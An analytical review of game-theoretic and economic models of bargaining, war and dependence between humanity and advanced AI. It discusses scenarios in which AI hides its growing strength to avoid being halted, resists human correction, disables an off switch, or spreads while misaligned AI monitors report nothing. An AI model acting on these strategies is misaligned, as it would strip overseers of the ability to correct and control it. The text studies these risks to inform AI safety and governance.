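The change comes at a chance of about 0.23. The speed of the fall matters as well as its size. If humans' chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in two equal yearly steps, they could keep the whole yield for two years and then settle for 2. Together, the yield and the settlement would be worth about 3.5 today, so humans would still fight. If the fall took three years, keeping the whole yield for that time and then settling for 2 would be worth about 4.2. Peace would then be just possible, although the AI would have to take almost nothing until the shift was complete.

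*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls such large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare". AI could be different. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is one sign of this, though nobody knows how to convert such gains into odds of winning a conflict.

The example also assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that Powell's explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. This matters a great deal for AI because humans who had defeated one AI system would still know how to build another. If victory gave them the resource for only ten years, fighting now would be worth about 2.3, less than the 2.8 that peace might bring. A preventive war would therefore make much more sense if the winners could stop anyone from rebuilding what they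 had destroyed.

### Goldstein's case for war between people and AGI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these models to AGI. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He also assumes that both sides act rationally, so any war he predicts would not require a blunder or an irrational leader. He gives three reasons to think war would be unusually likely or destructive.

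He begins with failures of information. Nobody can translate an AI system's test score into its chance of winning a war against people. Such a war would have no precedent. It might be fought over data and computer networks instead of territory, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, would be useless against software. AI systems also make decisions in ways people can't follow and far faster than people do, and they act unexpectedly in new situations.

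Uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore also gives reasons why people and AI systems would disagree about the odds. They may analyse the same evidence differently. People may be overconfident, and someone who thinks of AI as a tool that will always obey sees no need to bargain with it. Each side may also bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody has a good idea of the truth.

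In ordinary bargaining a weak party gains by looking strong, but in Mohseni's model of concealment a strong AI system gains by looking weak, so that people don't halt it. Either way, people learn little from the strength they observe. Goldstein would respond with better tests, more research into how AI systems reason, and war games involving AI. These would help reduce disagreement about each side's odds of winning, but they could also show people more clearly that they were about to fall behind.

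His second cause of war is a shift in power, and he expects AI to keep gaining on people for three reasons. Scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the data and compute used to train it, suggest that further investment will keep producing better models. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. And AI systems increasingly help improve AI, so each gain could speed up the next.

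These three reasons differ in strength. When growth is predictable and gradual, rational parties can often still reach a bargain, as Goldstein acknowledges, citing later work by Fearon. Sudden jumps would be worse, but some apparent jumps may come from scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a jump when the underlying ability rose smoothly. AI that speeds up its own development is the most worrying of the three, and METR's findings suggest that this has begun.

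Some bargains would shift power between people and an AI system. Accepting an off switch would weaken the system in every later dispute, while being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. States have faced similar difficulties. Baliga and Sjöström name the problem after King Ethelred of England, who paid Danish invaders to leave, even though paying an enemy makes it richer and therefore more dangerous. They also cite research on civil wars, where a settlement usually requires rebels to disarm, which leaves them at the mercy of the government they were fighting.

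Goldstein seems to go too far in saying that no obvious compromise exists over self-improvement because even a limited right to improve brings a limited shift in power. In the models that Baliga and Sjöström review, a series of small concessions can keep the peace if each one changes the balance only slightly and the parties can make short-term commitments. War may become unavoidable when a single concession takes one side across a threshold. People might therefore be able to negotiate over additional compute a little at a time, but would find it much harder to negotiate over a reliable off switch.

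### How a war might escalate

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would go. Both sides may prefer a limited war to a total one, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

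States often find such limits without negotiating them. The economist Thomas Schelling called the obvious stopping places focal points. An army may stop at a coastline, or both sides may avoid nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the line. Many of these limits also depend on symmetry. A state that spares its enemy's cities can hope the enemy will spare its own.

AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory to offer in exchange. Data centres may stand inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack the systems, and the systems unable to defend themselves, without killing people who live nearby. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing symmetry. People could separate civilian AI from military AI, publish a list matching each human city to a computing centre, or even give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

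These proposals show how strange the problem is, but Goldstein may exaggerate it. AI systems that learn from human writing would know about coastlines, hostages and the Geneva Conventions, and might well expect people to respect the same limits. They could also talk to their opponents, and focal points are most useful to parties that can't communicate. The AI systems' lack of anything to lose in return is harder to fix and might make a war more destructive, but it doesn't explain why one would start.

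### The most dangerous gap and the worst one

Goldstein limits his argument to a middle range of AI power. AI much weaker than people could not threaten them, and AI vastly stronger than people would have no reason to bargain, just as people do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. Bargaining helps both sides by sparing them the losses of a fight, but a side that can win with almost no losses does not get that benefit.

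He calls this range wide, but AI may not stay in it for long. Bargaining models would then apply only briefly, but that period would include the decisions that determined what people could demand later.

Humans are most likely to fight when the AI's lead is small and about to become large, but they do worst once it is large, even if there is no war. In the worked example, once the odds have stopped changing, any peaceful settlement gives humans between 10*p* − 1 and 10*p* + 1, where *p* is their chance of winning a war. They get between 4 and 6 at even odds, and between 0 and 2 with one chance in ten. Neither set of odds leads to war by itself, because in each case there is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. War breaks out when the odds shift too quickly from the first to the second.

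Most research on bargaining between people and AI is about whether they will fight, but Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain with life before AI. A deal that both sides accept can still leave one of them worse off than if they had never met, though people often assume otherwise. In bargaining theory, each side only has to do at least as well as it would if the talks failed. If people would lose half of what they had before AI when talks failed, they would be better off accepting a deal that left them with just over half. That loss could come from war, or from an AI system outbidding people for land and energy. How much people could demand would depend partly on how long AI systems continued to need them.

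### When people would stop AI progress

People could prevent a shift in power without war by halting AI development while they still can, and they may lose much less this way than by fighting. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. People and AI first agree on how to divide resources. People can then halt development and keep that agreement, or let development continue and bargain again with a more capable AI that needs them less and can demand better terms.

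People halt if they expect the second agreement to give them less than the first. If an increase in the AI's independence, bargaining power or capacity for harm is enough to make them halt, so is any larger increase. Halting may waste a great deal, because a more capable AI could produce so much that both sides would gain from going ahead, provided people received a large enough share. If the AI could commit in the first period to giving them that share, people would halt only when halting wasted nothing.

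Mohseni gives an example where the AI's capability rises fiftyfold and resources also become more productive in human hands. He measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on human welfare. When the weight is 0.8, people receive all the resources in the first period. By the second, 30 percent would make them just as well off, because each unit produces more. A binding promise of slightly more than 30 percent would leave people better off than halting and let the AI use nearly 70 percent for its own goal, but without the promise both sides may lose the gain.

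In the same example, Mohseni tries many combinations of the AI's eventual independence and bargaining strength. When the AI cares nothing for people, people halt wastefully in 65 percent of the combinations. At an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86 percent, because a kinder AI gives people a better first agreement and so more to protect. It falls to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These percentages depend on the numbers he chose and are not forecasts, but they show that moderate alignment doesn't necessarily make people more willing to go ahead.

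The model makes halting look easier than it would be. It treats people as a single party that can stop development and knows what the next agreement would bring. In practice, governments and companies would have to act together, and they might learn too late that the AI had changed. An AI system that expected them to halt it might also try to stop them, which would lead to the conflict that halting was supposed to avoid.

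### Could AI make promises binding?

AI systems might make more credible promises than governments. No government can show a rival what it will do in ten years, because voters may replace it. An AI system is a program whose code people could in principle inspect. If they could verify that it would leave them half of the contested resource however strong it became, the equal split in the worked example would hold and neither side would need to fight.

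People cannot yet inspect an AI system's code to confirm that it will keep a promise, because today's systems are still opaque. They would also have to know that the system was running the code they had inspected, and that it could not train a successor that was not bound by the promise. An AI system would likewise have good reason to doubt a human promise never to shut it down, because nobody can inspect a parliament's future votes.

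People and AI could also build a separate system together to enforce a treaty, with the power to punish whichever side broke it. In the worked example, next year the AI could get 8 by fighting and 5 by keeping to the equal split, so the enforcer would need to be able to impose a loss of more than 3. An enforcer that could do this to a system with a nine-in-ten chance of defeating humanity might also be a danger to humanity.

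Mohseni raises this problem about laws in general. Once people have no leverage, the rules must be enforced either by another AI system, whose attitude to people then matters, or by a constraint inside the original system, which is a form of alignment. An enforcer might be easier to build safely than a general-purpose AI because its job would be narrower. For example, checking whether a data centre had exceeded a power limit is simpler than running an economy. But the stronger AI could search for ways to break the agreement without the enforcer recognising it.

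Mohseni notes that the terms of any binding promise are bargained over, so people would get better terms while they could still halt AI progress. Enforcement also has to keep working against systems that will be more capable than the ones that made the promise. Commitment devices look most useful near parity, when people could still test them and refuse to go ahead if they failed. Nobody has built a device that could bind an AI system much more capable than its makers.

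### Would AI systems fight at all?

The bargaining model treats AI as one party, although there may be millions of systems belonging to rival companies and states. Goldstein replies that they could learn to act together in stages. They might strike first, then pool money for research, and later form forces to protect one another. They would not need a government to start a war, since most wars today are civil wars. But he also cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off twenty people if they can't coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems that think differently and tying each one to a particular country.

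Division among AI systems would make it harder for them to win, so it would reduce the shift in power that makes people want to fight. But it would also make a settlement harder to reach, because no system could make promises on behalf of the others or of systems not yet trained. People are divided too, so a government might refuse to fight its AI systems while a rival kept using its own, and the two governments might go to war over AI instead.

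Another objection is that a patient AI system would wait, and the worked example supports this. If humans held back this year, the AI could expect 8 next year, which is worth 7.2 today, while fighting now would bring it only 4. The side losing ground, which would usually be humanity, has the stronger reason to start a preventive war. An AI system would have reason to strike first mainly if it expected humans to attack soon.

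An AI that waits can still be dangerous. If people failed to notice that it was gaining on them, they would have no reason to fight, and a year later they would have to accept whatever terms the much stronger AI offered. The AI could therefore prevent a war by hiding its growth, but people would be worse off. Peaceful behaviour during rapid growth is also weak evidence of what a system will do afterwards, because a hostile system that was waiting might behave the same way as a friendly one.

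Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argued in a 2024 essay that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni considers a version of this argument in which people want only goods to consume. Rich AI systems could satisfy such people with a small share of their resources, and an AI whose goal required only limited resources would gain little by taking the rest. It would lose less by trading with people, or leaving them alone, than by fighting them.

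The bargaining models support part of this. Goldstein notes that a rising power may have less reason to overturn an arrangement if it profits from trade, and he recommends contract and property rights for AI systems partly to encourage trade. In the worked example, suppose that war would also end valuable trade, so that the AI would lose 2.4 from fighting instead of 1, while humans would lose the same as before. The AI would then accept less next year, peace could be worth almost 4.1 to humans today, and they would no longer have to fight. But trade does not remove the commitment problem, because people would still need to know that it would remain more attractive to the AI than war after power had shifted.

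Barnett's argument also depends on the AI's goals. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing when bargaining fails if the AI can achieve its goal without taking anything they have. But a system that could always use more land and energy would give something up by leaving any to people. Nobody knows which kind of system future AI would resemble more, and one system with unlimited goals could be enough to cause trouble.

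People may want the ability to correct an AI as well as consumption. Mohseni considers this case and finds that even an AI with very limited goals may resist giving people that ability, because correction could stop it from achieving its goals. Suppose that people value control and consumption equally, that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and that it has achieved its goal in full. If full human control gave people an even chance of correcting the AI, it would accept that control only if it put at least half of its weight on human welfare. If they were certain to correct it, the minimum would rise to two thirds. An AI might therefore feed and house people generously but still refuse to let them govern it.

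## How long AI systems will need people

If AI systems needed human work to keep running, they would have a reason to keep people able and willing to do it. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will still need each other even if AI becomes better than people at every task. People would then have leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm its interests. They could have this leverage even if they did not understand the systems and could not defeat them.

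### Work for people when AI is better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may surpass people at every task but argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs. His argument rests on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if he gives up less by doing it than others would, even if they do it better.

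In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, while a human doctor can provide $200 worth. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour. Using it on the patient would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at medical care.

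This argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks computing power, or compute, is such a limit, because AI needs it and human brains don't. He thinks the argument would hold even if compute became cheap, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. But suppose factories could keep adding compute until the amount in his example cost only $100. In an hour, the doctor does a fifth as much good as AI does with that compute, so patients would pay her no more than $20. She would still have a comparative advantage and perhaps a job, but at a tenth of her former pay. In the economic models that Mohseni cites, wages also fall to the cost of the compute that would replace the worker once AI can do every task.

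Smith calls his outcome possible, not guaranteed. If people could turn energy directly into more compute, he writes, it might be profitable to starve humans to run more AI. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and notes that chips have bottlenecks other than energy, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he put more weight on this danger and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, Steve Newman objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that do not hold for strong AI. The assumption that the supply of compute is fixed seems the most doubtful.

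A job does not by itself give anyone control over AI, but *The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), explains how work can bring political power. He distinguishes automation, where a machine does what a worker used to do, from augmentation, where it helps people do things they couldn't do before. Augmented workers remain indispensable, so they keep bargaining power in politics as well as over pay. No single person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business, and nobody can own what another person knows, so companies have had to share income and decisions with many people. If that knowledge were in machines instead, a few owners could control all of it.

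Brynjolfsson agrees that a fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely through payments to people. But he argues that people who lived on those payments without contributing anything would find it hard to object if the payments were cut. He calls this the Turing Trap because people without power would have no way to regain it. He thinks society can avoid it by favouring AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them, and he expects the first kind to create more value. That advice fits AI at or below human level. With far stronger AI, adding a person to the team might make the work slower or worse, and employers would then pay for human involvement only if the law required it.

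### When an exchange can benefit both sides

In a November 2026 preprint that has not yet had peer review, Mohseni models how much AI must need people for both to gain from an exchange. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the share of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation. People need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI, and sustaining human workers and institutions also takes a certain share. If the AI cares nothing for people, an exchange can benefit both sides only if θ is below 1 minus the larger of these two shares.

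Suppose AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, and sustaining human work takes 0.1 of all resources. People need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as before, so x_h is 0.2. If θ is 0.5, the AI can produce half its full output alone, so it gains from any deal in which it gives up less than half the resources. Giving people 0.3 would benefit both sides. If θ rises to 0.8, the AI gains only if it gives up less than 0.2, while people gain only if they receive more than 0.2, so no exchange can benefit both.

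Higher productivity postpones that point, but only up to a limit. If resources became twenty times as productive, people would need only 0.05 of them, but sustaining human work would still take 0.1. Exchange would then fail at θ = 0.9.

The AI's capability does not appear in the condition. If a system becomes ten times as capable, its output grows tenfold both with and without people's help, so the fraction it gains from cooperating stays the same. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still need human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are. A system could surpass every scientist and still depend on miners and electricians. That dependence would end if AI could do all human work, including using robots to build and maintain everything computing requires. It might never end if new tasks for people kept appearing.

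Comparative advantage guarantees only that θ is below 1. If θ were 0.95, people would still add something, and the AI would gain by paying them up to 5 percent of the resources. If people needed 20 percent to be as well off as before AI existed, they would have jobs but be worse off. Several AI systems competing for human help could bid the payment up to 1 − θ, but no higher, because above that each would do better alone.

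Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because what they receive also depends on the AI's bargaining power, which includes advantages such as speed and patience. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep human work going, unless they could do better by refusing. In the example, that is 10 percent of the resources, which would leave people with about 62 percent of their former well-being by Mohseni's measure. This could happen even if the AI depended on them completely.

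Mohseni also describes a possible path of AI development in which people need a third of the resources and the AI gains bargaining power as it improves. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but the deal they actually reach gives people less than they need once θ passes about 0.34. He chose the numbers himself, so they can't be used to predict how soon this would happen, but the example shows that people could start losing from the relationship while AI still needed them for most of its output.

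### The costs people could impose

People could also threaten to damage the AI if it refused them a fair share. Mohseni measures this threat as a fraction of the AI's full output and adds it to what the AI gains from cooperation. In the example with x_h at 0.2, if θ has reached 0.9, cooperation is worth 0.1 to the AI, so people would also need to be able to destroy more than 0.1 of its output. If the AI no longer needed them at all, the threat would have to exceed 0.2.

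A threat to destroy a fixed amount of an AI's output becomes less useful as that output grows. If people could destroy data centres producing 30 of an AI's 100 units of output, they could threaten 30 percent of it. Once the AI produced 1,000 units, the same attack would threaten only 3 percent. A working off switch would stop all of the AI's output, however large it became. But a far stronger AI would have a reason to disable the switch and a better chance of doing so.

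Mohseni uses "mutualism" for a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other. A relationship based only on threats doesn't qualify, because the AI would prefer that people did not exist. It would treat them well only as long as it believed the threat, which would be subject to the same failures of information that can cause wars. He still recommends preserving people's ability to harm or hinder AI, since they would have no other leverage once it became independent.

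### How much an independent AI would have to care

If θ reached 1 and people could impose no significant cost, only the AI's own goals would lead it to leave them anything. In Mohseni's model, an AI of capability *k* must give up *k*x_h of its own goal to leave people the share x_h. In return it secures the level of welfare people had before AI, which is 0.632 in the model's units. It does better by leaving them this share than by keeping everything only if its alignment, the weight it puts on human welfare, is at least

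*k*x_h / (*k*x_h + 0.632).

With x_h at 0.2, the requirement rises as follows. The last column gives the exact requirement for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power.

| AI capability *k* | Minimum alignment | With nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

A weight such as 0.97 has meaning only in the units that Mohseni chose, so nobody could test a real system against it. The upward trend holds in any units, but it depends on his assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. Goals are insatiable in this sense if, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more to it relative to its worth to people. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have such goals, since better technology would let it make more paperclips from every tonne of metal.

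If the assumption is false, the required alignment need not approach 1. If technology kept resources as productive for people as they were useful to the AI, even an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need an alignment of only about 0.73, however capable it became. Mohseni also tested thousands of combinations of assumptions. Where AI was nearly independent, bargained strongly and could do people great harm, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not.

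He doubts that technology can keep reducing what people need, because they will always require some land, food and energy. That seems right, but developers also have some choice over whether an AI system's goals can be satisfied. A system trained to finish limited jobs and then stop would not have insatiable goals, though one told to maximise a company's profits might have nearly insatiable ones. Satiable goals could therefore protect people even if developers could not achieve near-perfect alignment.

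Alignment that looks sufficient may also fall short if the AI cares about a measurement of human welfare instead of welfare itself. Suppose its nominal alignment is 0.97, but the measurement reflects only half of any change in people's welfare. By Mohseni's formula, the AI would behave like a system with an alignment of 0.94, which is too low for a capability of 100.

These results support the view that the outcome depends on what AI cares about. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues, in remarks that Mohseni cites, that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. A baby depends on its mother's care and has no leverage in Mohseni's sense, because it supplies nothing she needs to survive and has no real power to hurt her. People in that position may be very well cared for, but they wouldn't be in control. Russell's proposal for machines that are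 unsure what people want also relies on the machines' goals and not on their need for people. Unlike Hinton's, it aims for machines that accept correction.

### Lessons from mitochondria and draft horses

Some very unequal partnerships in nature look like counterexamples because they have lasted for ages. Mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and their hosts have kept them for well over a billion years. But most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. At least one host, a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way of doing the one essential job the mitochondrion still did.

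Draft horses were dispensable in the same way. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work. Smith acknowledges that horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. That advantage did not save them, because they needed urban land and human attention, which had become more valuable in other uses.

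Mohseni concludes that unequal partnerships last either because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker side's reproduction. Pet ownership is an example of the second kind. Many owners need no work from their dogs and look after them out of affection, but they also decide which dogs may breed. If AI kept people on similar terms, people might be comfortable but would no longer be in control.

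The comparison with horses is incomplete because people start with property, governments and the ability to see what is coming. They could, for example, vote to tax the machines that replace them. It is unclear whether these advantages would survive once the economy no longer needed human work.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human political institutions might not keep control of more capable AI systems. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it loses something when its people are sick, uneducated or unwilling to cooperate. As AI takes over this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and votes and purchases would have less influence too. This could happen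 without any AI system planning a takeover, because each company or agency could replace people for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs or better results. These changes would reinforce one another. For instance, wealthy AI companies could influence politics, and governments could then remove obstacles to further automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may live better than before, from an absolute loss, in which people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Even the relative loss is serious for human control, because people who are comfortable but no longer needed may be unable to prevent the absolute loss later.

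The best evidence for the political part of this argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Mohseni cites research finding that states that rely little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such states to governments that would collect most of their revenue from AI. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are fairly well off on average, though they have little say in who rules them. The paper proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to help people. Such a tax could support people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI revenue.

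Norway shows that the link between revenue and accountability does not always hold. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one as it grew rich from them. Institutions built early may therefore outlast the economic conditions in which they arose. But Norway still needs its people as workers, and it pumps oil for an economy run by humans. No state has yet had to stay democratic after its citizens' labour became nearly worthless.

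The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says that their feedback loops all make the danger worse, and he thinks the argument gives too much weight to the technology and too little to people who might organise against it. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might set off protests, new laws or violent conflict before the technology arrived.

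This is a fair criticism, and the timing Jedlička describes would help people, because a strike hurts employers most while they still need the strikers. But his historical examples show only that societies can redirect a technology, not that the opponents of AI would win or that a conflict would leave ordinary people with more influence than before. Opponents would also need to recognise the danger while they still had leverage.

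*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use people and AI, suggests that AI could displace human workers with little warning. When firms mix human and machine work, improvements in AI can reduce the human share smoothly. But when some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement can make machine production cheaper and drive all the human firms out of business at once. Unemployment could therefore rise slowly and then jump. Smith describes a similar pattern in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which human work remains a valuable complement to machines until machines can do the last remaining task. Wages then collapse, though not to zero.

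Evidence from 2026 concerns much earlier stages. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) reports that software written by AI still depends heavily on people to judge, check and maintain it. So AI is far from independent even in programming, where it is strong. But the paper also warns that companies cutting junior jobs are losing the way people become experts. If so, people would become more dependent on AI before AI stopped depending on them. In Mohseni's model, that would weaken people's bargaining position, because they would lose more if cooperation ended.

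*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, such as users forming a distorted picture of reality or acting against their own values. It argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams were more efficient but made decisions that reflected human values less well, important work could move away from what people want while people were still doing part of it. The paper makes one early step of gradual disempowerment more plausible, but it does not show that economies or governments have begun to lose their reasons to serve people.

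### Why a patient ruler might let people prosper

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI with no concern for people might not ruin them. He builds on the economist Mancur Olson's account of predatory rulers. In that account, a passing bandit takes everything, but a ruler who expects to stay has reason to leave people enough to keep producing, because he can tax them again.

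In an example with invented numbers, an AI could steal everything people have and gain 10 this year. It would then gain only 1 in each later year, because people would have little reason or ability to produce. If it taxed them instead, it would gain 4 every year. An AI that valued each year's gains at 0.9 times the previous year's would value stealing at 19 in total and taxing at 40. It would prefer stealing only if it valued each year's gains at less than two thirds of the previous year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals, since an impatient AI might prefer to steal.

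An AI that could take from people only once might also refrain from doing so. People could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless the AI paid them in advance, because it could not steal goods they had not yet made. Thompson takes this idea from research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that outcomes would be very bad only if people could not punish the AI or escape to a rival AI, and the AI cared little about the future.

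People would still lose control in the outcome Thompson describes as avoiding catastrophe. The AI would tax them as much as it could without reducing its later income, and they would receive nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, where an owner might provide food and medical care because healthy slaves produce more. The AI might limit its own powers to encourage people to produce, but it would do so for its own benefit and could later remove those limits.

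Thompson and Mohseni disagree about the future because only Thompson assumes that human output will always be valuable to the AI. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people, its computing power might be worth more in other work, so it would leave the mining to them. Mohseni assumes that AI will eventually become independent of people and that leaving resources to them means it cannot use those resources itself.

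Suppose, in the invented example, that the AI could take over the mines and run them with its own machines, gaining 6 in each later year instead of 1. It would then gain 64 in total from removing people, compared with 40 from taxing them. The AI's patience would no longer protect people, because the more it valued the future, the more it would gain from removing them. Thompson says that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal and that people might pay it not to harm them by accident. But it is hard to see what people could offer an AI that needed nothing from them, unless they still owned something it wanted and could stop the AI from taking it.

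Smith's argument about jobs depends on the same point. If AI's owners, or the AI itself, can turn more land and energy into more AI, people compete with it for what they need to live, and comparative advantage will not guarantee them enough. The legal limits Smith proposes on data centres would prevent this. Such limits could preserve people's economic leverage for a long time, but only if people kept enough political power to enforce them.

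### Leverage belongs to whoever controls what is scarce

Even if AI still needed something that only humans could supply, most people might have no leverage. Suppose an AI needs one town to maintain its power plants, and two towns can do the work equally well. If the first asks for a generous payment, the second can ask for slightly less and still gain. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the winner is no better off than it would be without a deal. Mohseni proves that this holds however badly the AI needs the work. The towns could do better by bargaining together, as workers do in a union, but only if neither made a separate deal.

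Brynjolfsson argues that a person who controls an asset a company cannot do without can demand a say in its decisions as well as a higher income. The owners of advanced chip factories might be in that position, but millions of people with similar skills are not.

In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for people. For the rest of the population to stay better off too, the AI's alignment must be at least 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. Much of this difference comes from his assumptions that ordinary people have less bargaining power and lose more if bargaining fails. If he gives them the elite's strengths, they need no alignment when θ is 0.5. Their weaker position is partly realistic, though, because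 the AI could replace one ordinary supplier with another.

Average income could therefore rise while most people became worse off. Control over chips and data centres might give a government or company real power over AI, but everyone else would still depend on how that government or company treated them. The same would be true if AI remained an obedient tool, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects. The people giving it orders would have more power than everyone else, who would need either leverage over them or their goodwill. To have leverage, people in general would have to control the scarce input together, for example through a government they could still vote out.

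## Whether AI systems could check one another

Even if voters can remove a government, it still has to control the AI systems it uses. If no official can follow what a system is doing, another AI system might be able to. Several systems with different makers or goals could watch one another and report misconduct, much as rival branches of government restrain each other. People would then not need to be as capable as the systems to keep control of them.

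### The case for rivalry

James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others, so that liberty would not depend on virtuous officials. The science-fiction writer David Brin applied this idea to AI in a 2023 essay for Wired, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that societies have limited abuses of power mainly by setting powerful people against each other, and that AI systems with separate identities could compete in the same way, with people rewarding those that exposed wrongdoing by others. People would not need to match the systems' abilities, just as someone facing a very clever lawyer can hire another without having a law degree.

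In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could use even superintelligent systems to check each other's answers. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services built for limited tasks. He suggests that developers could prevent collusion by varying the systems' training, information and goals, and by rewarding each one for finding faults in the others.

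This proposal has two strengths. AI monitors could improve along with the systems they watch, whereas Rost's checks fail together because they all depend on people's ability to judge an AI system. Secrets are also hard to keep in a large group. If fifty systems knew of a plot and each had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that none would report it would be about half of 1 percent.

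AI systems could check one another only if the monitors could detect misconduct and did not share an interest in hiding it. People would also have to be able to act on the monitors' reports, which is hard. Suppose that one system in a hundred is misbehaving, and that a monitor catches half of the misbehaving systems but also accuses 2 percent of the others. Only about a fifth of its accusations would then be true. If the systems were about as capable as people, people could investigate each accusation. But if two far more capable systems accused each other, people might be unable to tell which was lying unless one of them offered evidence that was easy to check, such as a record of a payment.

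### When misaligned systems grow faster

Mohseni, whose main model treats AI as a single party, also considers a population of competing AI systems. Aligned systems leave people a share *x* of the resources they control. Misaligned ones try to keep everything, but monitors catch each with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, so misaligned systems spread if their expected penalty, *σq*, is smaller than the share *x* that aligned systems give up.

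Suppose *x* is 0.2, so aligned systems keep 0.8. If the penalty is 0.8 and the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.4, so misaligned systems keep only 0.6 and die out. If the chance of detection falls to 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.16, so misaligned systems keep 0.84 and gradually take over.

Even an inadequate penalty delays a takeover. Suppose misaligned systems began with 1 percent of the resources. By Mohseni's equation, they would reach half in the time it would take a system that kept everything and faced no penalty to double its resources about 166 times. Without any penalty, that time would fall to about 33 doublings.

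The monitors may themselves come from the population they watch. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors report nothing, so detection becomes less likely as misaligned systems spread. If the chance of detection starts at 0.5, the example changes as follows:

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What happens to misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 | They die out |
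| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 | They die out |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Tipping point |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 | They take over |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.08 | They take over |

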